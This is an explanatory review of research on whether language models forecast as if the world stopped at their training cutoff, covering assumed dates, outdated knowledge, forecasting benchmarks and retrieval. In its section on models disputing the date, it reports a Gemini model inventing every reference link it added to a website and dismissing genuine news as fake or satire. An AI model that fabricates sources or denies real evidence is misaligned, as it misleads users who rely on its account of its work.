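# Do language models forecast as if the world stays frozen at their training cutoff?

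## What it means to forecast as if the world stayed frozen

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it, including web pages, books, news and computer code. People ask chatbots built on these models for facts and also for forecasts, such as who will win an election or where prices will stand next spring. The text a model learned from ends at some date, but people keep asking it questions for months or years afterwards. It is reasonable to worry that the model forecasts as if the world had stopped on that date. But "frozen" covers at least three different faults, and a model can have one of them without the others.

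### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or none of its training text was written. Training sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and using the model does not change them. Updating them later is expensive and somewhat risky. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that training on new text can damage what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore seldom make major updates between releases.

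A model is already somewhat out of date on the day it comes out, and it becomes more so while it stays in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a training-data cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a commitment not to retire the model before 9 June 2027. Anyone who uses it in June 2027 will be relying on training data that ends more than sixteen months earlier. Some models stay in service even longer after their cutoff. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, which came out in September 2026, still lists the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025.

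Even that date is imprecise. February 2025 is Haiku's "reliable" cutoff, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Pęzik and colleagues tried to measure cutoffs from outside by asking a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for the date at which the answers got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023. OpenAI had stated July 2024, and the model itself answered September 2021 when the researchers asked. The release date is a safer bound. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend it as a strict upper limit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, except where the maker adds later facts to the model's instructions.

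The usual remedy for old knowledge is retrieval, which gives a model documents, such as recent news, when it answers, without changing its parameters. But a model may not have access to search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search separately, as a tool that developers can attach, and Anthropic's *Models overview* mentions that an organisation's administrator can switch search off. Pęzik and colleagues add that a model with search may still fail to recognise that a question depends on recent events, or may get incomplete results. Even complete results can only update the model to today, while a forecast is about what happens between today and some later date.

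### Three meanings of "frozen"

Most literally, forecasting as if the world stayed frozen means assuming the wrong date. A model has no clock. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the company's chat apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, but the prompts that do this don't apply to the programming interface developers use to build their own products. When nobody supplies a date, a model still acts as if it were some particular date, which is its assumed present. This can differ from the date the model gives when asked. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by comparing the year models state with the year their verb tenses imply.

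The phrase can also describe a model that relies on out-of-date facts. Pęzik and colleagues asked one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, indirectly, whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that European rules of February 2024 had set the limit at exactly that value. The researchers measured the model's knowledge as ending around October 2023. Knowing the right date would not have helped the model, and the question did not require a forecast.

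"Frozen" can also describe a forecast that expects too little change between now and the date in question. This meaning matters most for forecasting, and neither of the other two implies it.

A model can have the right date but old facts. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's standing instructions for chats with that model, supplies the current date and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from today. It also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Opus 5's training data ends before that, so the notice is its only source on the suspension. These gaps need not make the model forecast too little change, since a sensible person who had been out of contact since May would expect a good deal to have happened.

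A model given this morning's news with all the dates removed may have every fact right and still count the wrong number of weeks to an election. A forecaster can also expect too little change despite having current facts and the right date. For example, an analyst who reads the papers every day might put the chance of each shaky government falling this year at 1%, when about 5% of such governments do.

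Researchers have sometimes treated these two faults as one. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defined "nostalgia bias" as an over-reliance on historical data that limits a model's ability to represent the present or predict the future. Giving a model recent news might correct its representation of the present without improving its predictions.

### Level, trend and base-rate persistence

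To say that a forecast predicts too little change, we need to say what we are comparing it with. Every forecast assumes that something from the past will continue, but that can be different things. Suppose a district records 100 cases of a disease in one week, 120 the next and 144 the week after. To forecast the number of cases four weeks later, we could assume that the weekly count stays at 144 or that it keeps growing by 20% a week.

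Level persistence means forecasting that a quantity or state of affairs will stay where it is. It gives 144.

Trend persistence means forecasting that the recent rate of change will continue. Cases have grown by 20% a week, so the forecast is 144 × 1.2⁴, or about 299. (Someone who carried forward the last weekly rise of 24 cases, rather than the percentage, would get 240. That is trend persistence too, with a different idea of what the trend is.)

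Base-rate persistence means forecasting that events will keep happening as often as they did in the past. Suppose the district has records of ten earlier outbreaks that reached about this size. Four weeks later, three had shrunk to between 60 and 100 weekly cases, five stood between 100 and 300, and two had passed 300. The forecast then gives these three ranges probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Ordinary business forecasting works in much the same way. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods for forecasting demand, suggests taking the fifth-largest of 100 past observations as the level that demand will stay below 95% of the time.

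These forecasts differ widely, and only the first is frozen in the everyday sense, but each holds something fixed: the count, the growth rate, or the record of how outbreaks go. If a new and very effective vaccine reaches the district and cases fall by 30% a week instead of rising by 20%, there will be about 35 cases after four weeks. Level persistence is then too high by 109 cases and trend persistence by 264. The base-rate forecast also misses, because no outbreak in the records had fallen so low.

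The vaccine is a structural break: a change in the process that produces events, after which past levels, trends and frequencies mislead. Economists have a precise version. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe a model which, in its simplest form, is

yₜ = zₜδⱼ + uₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome at time t, zₜ is whatever drives it, uₜ is random error, and δⱼ is a coefficient that measures how strongly zₜ affects yₜ. The subscript j numbers the regimes, which are periods when the coefficient stays constant before jumping at a break date. In the outbreak example, zₜ is last week's cases, yₜ is this week's cases, and the vaccine lowers δ from 1.2 to 0.7.

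A trend can reverse without a structural break. An outbreak can die down because the disease runs out of people to infect, in which case the same process produces both the rise and the fall. Trend persistence fails here, but base-rate persistence works because the old records include many outbreaks that peaked. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had to make this distinction in real data. They tested models on American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, nearly all of which belong to the same natural cycle of epidemics, and left out 1963 to 1965 because regulators licensed a measles vaccine in March 1963.

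A break that has already happened can also mislead a forecaster, and how badly depends on which part of the past the forecaster uses. *SynForecast* (2026), a paper on artificial test data, tested this with 300 monthly series in two versions, identical until one version jumped to a new level. A rule that repeats the last season was unaffected unless the jump fell within that season. A neural network given only the latest 18 months did badly when the jump fell inside that window, but earlier jumps barely affected it. A method that fits the whole history was slightly less accurate after any jump six or more months back. A language model is at a greater disadvantage than any of these if the break comes after its cutoff, because its training text contains no information about the new level. That information can come only from retrieval or from a user who mentions it.

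### When is a forecast biased towards the status quo?

Forecasting no change is often correct, so it isn't a fault in itself. Psychologists use "status quo bias" to mean a preference for defaults. *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, uses the term the same way, citing Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988). For forecasts, the useful meaning is giving change a lower probability than the available evidence warrants.

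One missed event can't show that a model forecasts as if the world stayed frozen. If a forecaster gives a coup a 5% chance and the coup happens, the 5% may still have been reasonable, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The test needs many questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about whether some state of affairs will change, and its probabilities average 6%. If those probabilities are right, about 12 changes should occur. If 24 occur, the probabilities were too low on average, and luck is a poor explanation, because the count would typically differ from 12 by only three or four if the questions were independent. Real questions often aren't independent, since a single war can settle dozens of them at once, so the changes need to come from many separate causes.

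Researchers also have to choose the questions without regard to the answers. A set that contains only surprises will make every forecaster look biased. Paleka and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem when researchers write questions afterwards from news reports. Those questions lean towards things that happened, because newspapers rarely report when something unremarkable doesn't happen.

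The test checks a form of calibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, explain that probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so events given a 6% chance should happen about 6% of the time. They also explain why calibration isn't enough. If changes happen in 12% of cases, a forecaster who answers 12% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has no status quo bias, but would give Switzerland the same chance of a coup as a country on the edge of one.

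Researchers therefore use scores that reward both qualities. For yes-or-no questions, the usual one is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a change a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. If such changes happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always answers 10% will average 0.09, and one who always answers 0% will average 0.10. Because a forecaster who rules out all rare changes can still have a respectable average, the Brier score is a weak way to detect this fault.

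For numerical outcomes the usual score is the CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and the bracket equals 1 if the actual outcome y is z or less, and 0 otherwise. So the formula computes a Brier score for the question "will it be z or less?" at every possible threshold z and adds up the results. Suppose a forecaster can't choose between level and trend persistence in the outbreak, and puts half the probability on 144 cases and half on 299. The vaccine arrives and the count is 35. For thresholds from 35 to 144, the forecast gave no chance that the count would be that low, which adds 1 × 109 to the score. From 144 to 299 it gave a 50% chance, which adds 0.25 × 155, or about 39. The total is about 148 cases. Putting all the probability on 144 would have scored 109, and putting it all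 on 299 would have scored 264.

The choice between the Brier score and the CRPS can change which model looks better. If the question is whether cases will exceed 200 and they don't, confident forecasts of 299 and 29,900 get the same Brier score, but the second gets a far worse CRPS. Merrill and colleagues found tasks on which more capable models do better by Brier score and worse by CRPS.

### The four views

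People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about what language models do. There are four main views:

1. Models take their training date for the present, and their forecasts start from the wrong day.
2. Models merely lack recent news, and would forecast soundly if they had it.
3. Expecting little change is usually right, so much of what looks like a frozen picture of the world is good forecasting.
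4. Models extend recent patterns too far, and after a period of fast growth they expect too much change rather than too little.

Some of the disagreements between these views can be tested. If the problem is a mistaken date, stating the date should improve forecasts even when the model gets no news. If the problem is missing news, stating the date alone should help little, and retrieval should remove most of the error. If the third view is right, change should happen about as often as the models' probabilities imply over a fair set of questions. If the fourth view is right, forecasts should err in the direction of the latest trend, even when the model has the right date and all the current figures.

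The sharpest disagreement is over structural breaks. Someone who thinks models only lack news will expect a model to adjust once it reads about the vaccine, while someone who thinks models extend patterns too far will expect the old growth rate to keep raising the forecast. Both could be right about different questions. The same model might get the date wrong when forecasting an election and extend a growth curve too far when forecasting an epidemic.

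## The view that models take their training date for the present

People wrote all of a model's training text before its knowledge cutoff, and each treated the day of writing as the present. In a collection of text that ends in December 2023, the word after "in 2019 there" is usually "was", and the word after "in 2026 there" is more likely to be "will". A model that learns to continue such text also learns that the past tense gives way to the future near the end of the collection. If the model takes that point for the present, a forecast requested in 2026 starts from 2023, perhaps even when the user has told the model the date.

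### What verb tenses reveal

The best evidence for this view comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who measured the verb-tense pattern. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" for successive years and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and grouped "is", "are" and "will" together because English also uses the present tense for scheduled events. A model's tense year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

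The researchers ran this test on 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. On average, the tense year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models, exactly right for four and too late for one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with data to December 2023, had a tense year of 2022. So the present that models assume tends to fall somewhat before their cutoff.

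The result held for whole sentences as well as for the one odd phrase. The researchers compared sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021" and "The mood is celebratory in 2021". The models assigned both versions increasing probability for years up to the cutoff and much lower probability for years beyond it.

### Two notions of "now"

Researchers can also ask a model what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. They followed two OLMo2 models, whose maker publishes the training data and saved copies from each stage of training, and found that the stated year and the tense year form at different times during training.

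The tense year comes from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. For the smaller OLMo2 model, it was 2021 after a first stage on a large web collection and 2023 after a second stage on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Later training barely changed it. Counts of which tenses appear with which years also shifted later between the two collections, so the model seems to have learned the tense year from how the text pairs tenses with years.

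Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations. Before this step, the same model's answers varied widely across the ten prompts, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterward, whenever the model replied with a year, it answered 2023. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more from the fine-tuning data, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added a fixed amount to all such numbers, the model's answer shifted by the same amount. Fine-tuning apparently teaches the model to settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which.

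Predicting tense and stating the year also work differently inside the model. In the larger OLMo2 model, the researchers could switch the predicted tense by changing a single direction in the model's internal activity at the last token of the year in the prompt. They found no single place that controlled the stated year, because the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

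The models' factual answers also don't point to one consistent date. The researchers asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. These answers suggested an earlier date than the models' verb tenses did.

### Attempts to move the date

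Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried three methods of changing both years at once, using versions of the smaller OLMo2 model, and all three failed.

The simplest was the prompt "The current year is" followed by each of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. A version of the model fine-tuned with prompts of this kind stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its tense year matched the target 1.7% of the time (six of the 351 years).

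They also fine-tuned eight models on conversations with all the years shifted. In every model, the stated year was within a year of the target. The tense year matched the target in only one model, whose target was 2029. It came close for the 2041 target (2040), moved part of the way for 2058 (2050), and stayed at 2022 for 2223.

Finally, they edited the model's parameters directly. One kind of edit set the stated year exactly to the target but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. Another brought the tense year within six years of the target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

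The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for ordinary use, which doesn't require a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. A deployed model is typically off by a year or two, and stating the year in the prompt sometimes worked for nearby years. When told it was 2029, the model had a tense year of 2029, but when told it was 2041, it had a tense year of 2024.

The model also had only about a billion parameters. The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine others, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The tense year matched between 0.3% and 53.3% of target years, depending on the model. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had the highest share. It also stated the right year every time, but so did a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, whose tense year matched only 1.1% of targets. Larger models may do better, but not reliably, and the largest one tested is probably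 far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Where to write today's date

These experiments suggest that a model's ability to repeat today's date is poor evidence that the date affects anything else it writes. They don't show whether this matters for large commercial models, or for anything besides grammar. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested both.

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which gave most old addresses a new province. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform, in that they gave the new province for at least half of 80 old addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, these models tended to answer with the old provinces, and 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better,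 but only gave the new province alone for 41 of the 80. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised the score to as much as 100%.

Phan and Nguyen then put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. When reasoning was on and the date was in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. That comparison changes both the reasoning setting and the position of the date, but for most models the date worked better in the question than in the system prompt.

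The exact percentages deserve some caution. Phan and Nguyen planned the tests of where to put the date after seeing their first results, and ran each test once on 80 addresses. The wording of the questions also favours the old province as an answer. The main questions include the old province in the address, and even the versions that leave it out name a district that no longer exists. A clerk asked such a question might reasonably suppose that the person wanted the old province.

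*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for older facts in open models. When a model held both the old fact and the new one but favoured the old, a date at the start of the prompt brought out the new fact in 61% to 81% of cases. So a date can work, at least when the model has already learned what changed. The practical lesson for prompt writers is to put the date in the question, ask for an answer as of that date, and let the model reason before answering.

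Changing the date in a prompt can also change answers to questions that don't depend on it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models such questions in tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and varied only the date in the system prompt, between 2024 and 2026. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points because the switches mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. So if a forecast changes when somebody adds the date, the model may only be reacting to different text in the prompt, rather than reasoning from the new date.

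### Why a cutoff is not one date

Besides being hard to pin down from outside, a cutoff may not be a single date at all.

An early method of dating cutoffs used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity on text from successive months and looked for the point where the text became less familiar to the model. The method worked well on *New York Times* articles. For the models they tested, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in the training data. The method was much less accurate on successive versions of Wikipedia articles. RedPajama's training data ran to June 2023, but the best match was June 2019. According to Pęzik and colleagues, Cheng's team traced such gaps to outdated material in newer web crawls and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove.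 A 2023 crawl, for example, includes pages unchanged since 2015. On the 13 base models that van Adrichem's team tested, the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years on average, about three times the error of the method based on verb tenses.

Perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The news questions from Pęzik and colleagues require only the model's answers. For several models, the answers got worse at more than one date. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but not the first.

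Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model was mainly trained on data up to early 2023 and selectively updated later. But in their results, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Mistral Medium also have their first drop in February 2023, within about a week of Claude's, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. A shared source of web text or a change in the difficulty of the questions might explain the coincidence. The scores reflect caution as well as ignorance, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period.

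A model's knowledge often thins out well before its official cutoff. A model that takes its training date for the present may therefore place the present at different dates for different subjects, such as 2023 for one and late 2024 for another.

### Models that dispute the date

Some users have seen a model contradict them about what year it is. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked Nano Banana, an image model from Google, for the main world events of December 2024. It replied that this date was in the future. In a post that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, Willison pointed out that Google's documentation gave a cutoff of June 2025, so December 2024 fell within the model's training period.

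Most of the other cases also involve Google's models. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* describes one from April 2025, in which a programmer noticed that the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the programmer asked what day it was, the model apologised for its mistake and then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of an argument he had with an early version of Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search results, it dismissed them as AI-generated and listed details that it said showed they were fake. Karpathy later realised that the search tool was off, and the model accepted the date once it was on. He guessed that this version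 had an outdated system prompt. If so, the wrong year came partly from Google's instructions and not only from training.

That explanation doesn't cover what Jeff Kaufman described in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). Kaufman used Gemini 3.0 Pro in February 2026 with search on and the correct date in the prompt. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found recent news but described the reports in its reasoning as "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it took the stated date of 12 February 2026 as a sign that somebody was testing how it handled made-up scenarios. Kaufman reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, even though it treated the present as hypothetical in its reasoning.

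The results aren't always harmless. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes accepting the model's offer to add references about a current war to a website. The model invented every link, and its explanation was that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini chat service gave the same user several good, current links.

A chatbot can deny a recent event for reasons other than a mistaken date. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. *Wired* blamed the knowledge cutoff. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, instead blamed the system's decision about when to search. When the *Review*'s researchers asked ChatGPT the same question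 on 5 January, it searched the web and so answered correctly.

That explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it flatly denied the event instead of replying that it might be too recent for it to know about. A mistaken date would explain the denial, but so would a tendency to treat anything absent from the training data as false. Perplexity, another chatbot in *Wired*'s test, also dismissed the capture, even though it dated its own information to late 2025 and so had the time right to within weeks.

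People post about their strangest conversations, so these anecdotes can't establish how common the problem is. But they do show that a model given the correct date, and even current news, won't always treat them as real.

### From a wrong date to a wrong forecast

A mistaken date would harm some forecasts much more than others. Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2025 and the model treats that month as the present. In June 2026, someone asks it, without supplying any news, about a quantity that was 100 in January 2025 and has been growing by 20% a year.

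If the question asks where the quantity will stand "a year from now", the target date is June 2027, 29 months after the data ends. Continuing the trend gives 100 × 1.2^(29/12), or about 155. A model that counts the year from January 2025 forecasts for January 2026 and answers 120. It seems to assume a frozen world, even though it continued the trend correctly. If the question names June 2027, the error disappears, because the model has to cover the same 29 months whatever date it assumes for today.

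When a question has a deadline, a model that takes its training date for the present can expect too much change instead of too little. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, and somebody asks at the start of June 2026 whether it will fall by the end of December 2026. The question implies that the government is still standing, so seven months remain and the probability is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. A model that starts from January 2025 counts 24 months and gets about 38%.

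Even if models take their training date for the present, they won't necessarily show status quo bias. If the view is right, their errors should depend on how the question expresses time, and should shrink when the question states both today's date and the target date. Many forecasting questions already name a target date.

None of the studies cited here tests this prediction. Van Adrichem and colleagues set no forecasting task, and Phan and Nguyen asked about a map that was already official. The link between a model's assumed present and its forecast errors is still a fairly long inference. The tense test measures a model's choice of one word, made without reasoning. A model making a forecast usually reasons first, and it can subtract its cutoff from today's date to work out how much time it has missed. That calculation uses the stated year, which a prompt can easily change. The Vietnamese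 results suggest that reasoning and a date in the question together remove most of the problem, although Kaufman's examples show that reasoning can also lead a model to reject the correct date.

The view is therefore most plausible for quick answers to questions that don't state the date, such as "what will this cost next year?" It is a weak explanation for errors that a model still makes when it is given the date and reasons about the time that has passed.

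## The view that models lack recent news and are otherwise sound

A model can have the correct date, 1 June 2026, and still lack the result of an election held in March. According to the second view, gaps like this cause most of the bad forecasts that models make about events after their cutoff. On this view, the model lacks information about what has changed but doesn't treat the world as unchanged, and it would forecast sensibly if given the missing news.

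If models lack only recent news, their forecasts should get worse as events move further past the cutoff, because the models have missed more. Supplying the missed news should remove most of the error. Researchers have tested both predictions, but a model's memory of past events makes the first one hard to test.

### Temporal generalization

Zhu and colleagues define temporal generalization as a model's ability to align with the contexts of the past, present and future. In practice, researchers mostly want to know how quickly performance falls off after the cutoff. They can measure this by checking how well a model predicts newly written text. Zhu and colleagues used bits per character:

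BPC(T) = −Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / len(T)

T is a text, wᵢ is its i-th token (a word or part of one), p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it, and len(T) is the number of characters in T. A lower figure means the model predicted the text better. The figure rose for later BBC news articles but stayed nearly flat for later Wikipedia articles, because most new Wikipedia articles aren't about new things. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify samples of both, it labeled 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92% of the BBC texts as recent.

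Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on the web text of each year and tested each model on the text of every other year. They measured the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the prediction error, on text from year t, of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is L(s, t) − L(t, t), which adjusts for some years' text being harder to predict. It grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and it grew faster for text written after year s than for text written before it. Performance therefore declines somewhat even when nobody asks for a forecast, because the world and the way people write about it have changed.

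The alternative is to ask about dated events and track accuracy over time. This is closer to forecasting, but the task changes at the cutoff because a model may remember the answers for earlier events and has to predict later ones.

### FreshBench and Daily Oracle

Zhu and colleagues built a test of this kind, FreshBench, with questions from Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast public events. One question was which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on a given day. They compared accuracy before and after each model's release, not its cutoff. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release and 43% of those from July and August 2024. GPT-4o, released in 2024, fell from 62% to 39%. The decline had usually begun before release. Most of the 30 models in one comparison did significantly better on questions from five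 or more years before their release than on those from the last 20 months.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced a larger test, Daily Oracle. Each day, language models write questions from that day's news, such as where officials would report the second known US human case of bird flu. The study used 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. It tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

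Over those five years, average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions, a relative drop of 21.55%, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions, a relative drop of 11.33%. By the end, the average model was barely better on true/false questions than random guessing, which would get half of them right. Part of the reason is that Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral refused roughly 10% to 30% of the true/false questions. But accuracy also fell when the researchers left refusals out.

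The averages combine models with different cutoffs, so they can't show whether the cutoff itself matters. Dai and colleagues also give yearly rates of decline before and after the cutoff for the five models whose cutoffs they knew. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4.23% per year before its cutoff and 18.54% per year afterwards. Its decline on true/false questions slowed from 5.83% per year to 1.96%. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of the ten combinations of model and question type.

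These models are now old, but newer ones also do much worse on questions whose answers they can't have seen. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), Chi, Chamoun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, without search, answered 69.2% of a set of questions correctly, but 52.7% when they removed the questions that had opened before its August 2025 cutoff.

### Losing the answers

The best evidence on what happens at the cutoff comes from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), although its purpose was to find out whether researchers can test forecasting on past events by telling a model to ignore what it knows about them.

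They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, another forecasting website. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers asked the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

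The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much more about elections and wars. Asking for reasoning made little further difference. The written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the stated date, yet the probabilities reflected later events. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events least often but had the largest gaps. Sometimes a model cited later events openly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to forecast, as of the start of 2023, whether a new country would join NATO that year, it wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified and gave a probability of 100%.

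The researchers also had to check that the later questions weren't simply harder. They did this by scoring the forecasts that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks of each question:

| Average Brier score | Resolved before all cutoffs | Resolved after all cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| People on Metaculus | 0.232 | 0.243 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, so difficulty can't explain why the models did so much worse on the second. (Li, Wang and colleagues label the 0.11 as the score with the instruction to ignore later knowledge. It fits the results without the instruction better, since the gaps they report with it are only 0.06 to 0.10.)

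The timing of the change also suggests that the models had memorized answers. GPT-5.1's scores worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the end of that year. On questions that resolved between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that resolved after both, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. The study shows this pattern for only these two models, but we would expect it if each model's training data stopped including the answers at its own cutoff. If the questions themselves had become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

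The 0.11 mostly measured memory, so the rise to 0.24 doesn't mean that the models became worse at forecasting. Only the 0.24 measures forecasting, and it is a weak result, because answering 50% to every question always scores (0.5)² = 0.25.

But the people did no better, even though they could read the news and the models couldn't. Early forecasts may seldom be much use on questions like these. In one of the study's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It used the past rate of about one signing a month to calculate a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of at least one, and answered 67%. No country signed, but relying on the base rate was reasonable, and a forecaster with no recent news could do a lot worse.

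### A study that found no drop

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The four Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions than on the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.1's score, where lower is better, fell from 0.211 to 0.183.

This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks. The later set begins on 30 June 2025, before the cutoffs the researchers list for three of the four Claude models, so their training data may have included some of the answers. The later questions also seem to have been easier, because two Qwen models with a cutoff of October 2023, whose training data should include few answers from either set, improved by 0.02 to 0.03.

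Opus 4.1 shows no drop, even though its listed cutoff is March 2025. The most likely explanation is that it didn't remember most of the events from before its cutoff, as its score of 0.211 on them suggests. Many Polymarket questions concern cryptocurrency prices, sports results or the weather, which get less coverage in training text than elections do. The size of the drop at a cutoff therefore depends heavily on how well known the events are.

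The study also provides a harder baseline than always answering 50%. A forecaster who gave every later question the overall frequency of "yes" as its probability would have scored 0.216. With no news, the Claude models beat that by 0.024 to 0.033, which suggests some forecasting skill, but not much.

### What happens when models get the news

To test the second prediction, researchers have to give the model news from before the outcome and exclude anything later, which could reveal the answer.

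Chi and colleagues let models search an archive of dated articles. They set the forecast date for each question halfway between its opening and its resolution, and hid everything published after that date. They also excluded questions that had opened before a model's cutoff. Across six models, search raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained about 21 percentage points and GPT-4o about six. With live web access, the average reached 88.8%, but the outcomes were online by then.

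In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let nine open models search old Reddit posts, instead of news articles, dated up to the day before each market closed. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight models, and Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the study used 216 markets chosen because the archive contained strong evidence about their outcomes. Where Reddit offered only speculation, retrieval made forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news sometimes harms forecasts too, such as when a model relies on a rumour or gives the latest story too much weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), small models did not consistently benefit from seeing every update instead of only the latest.

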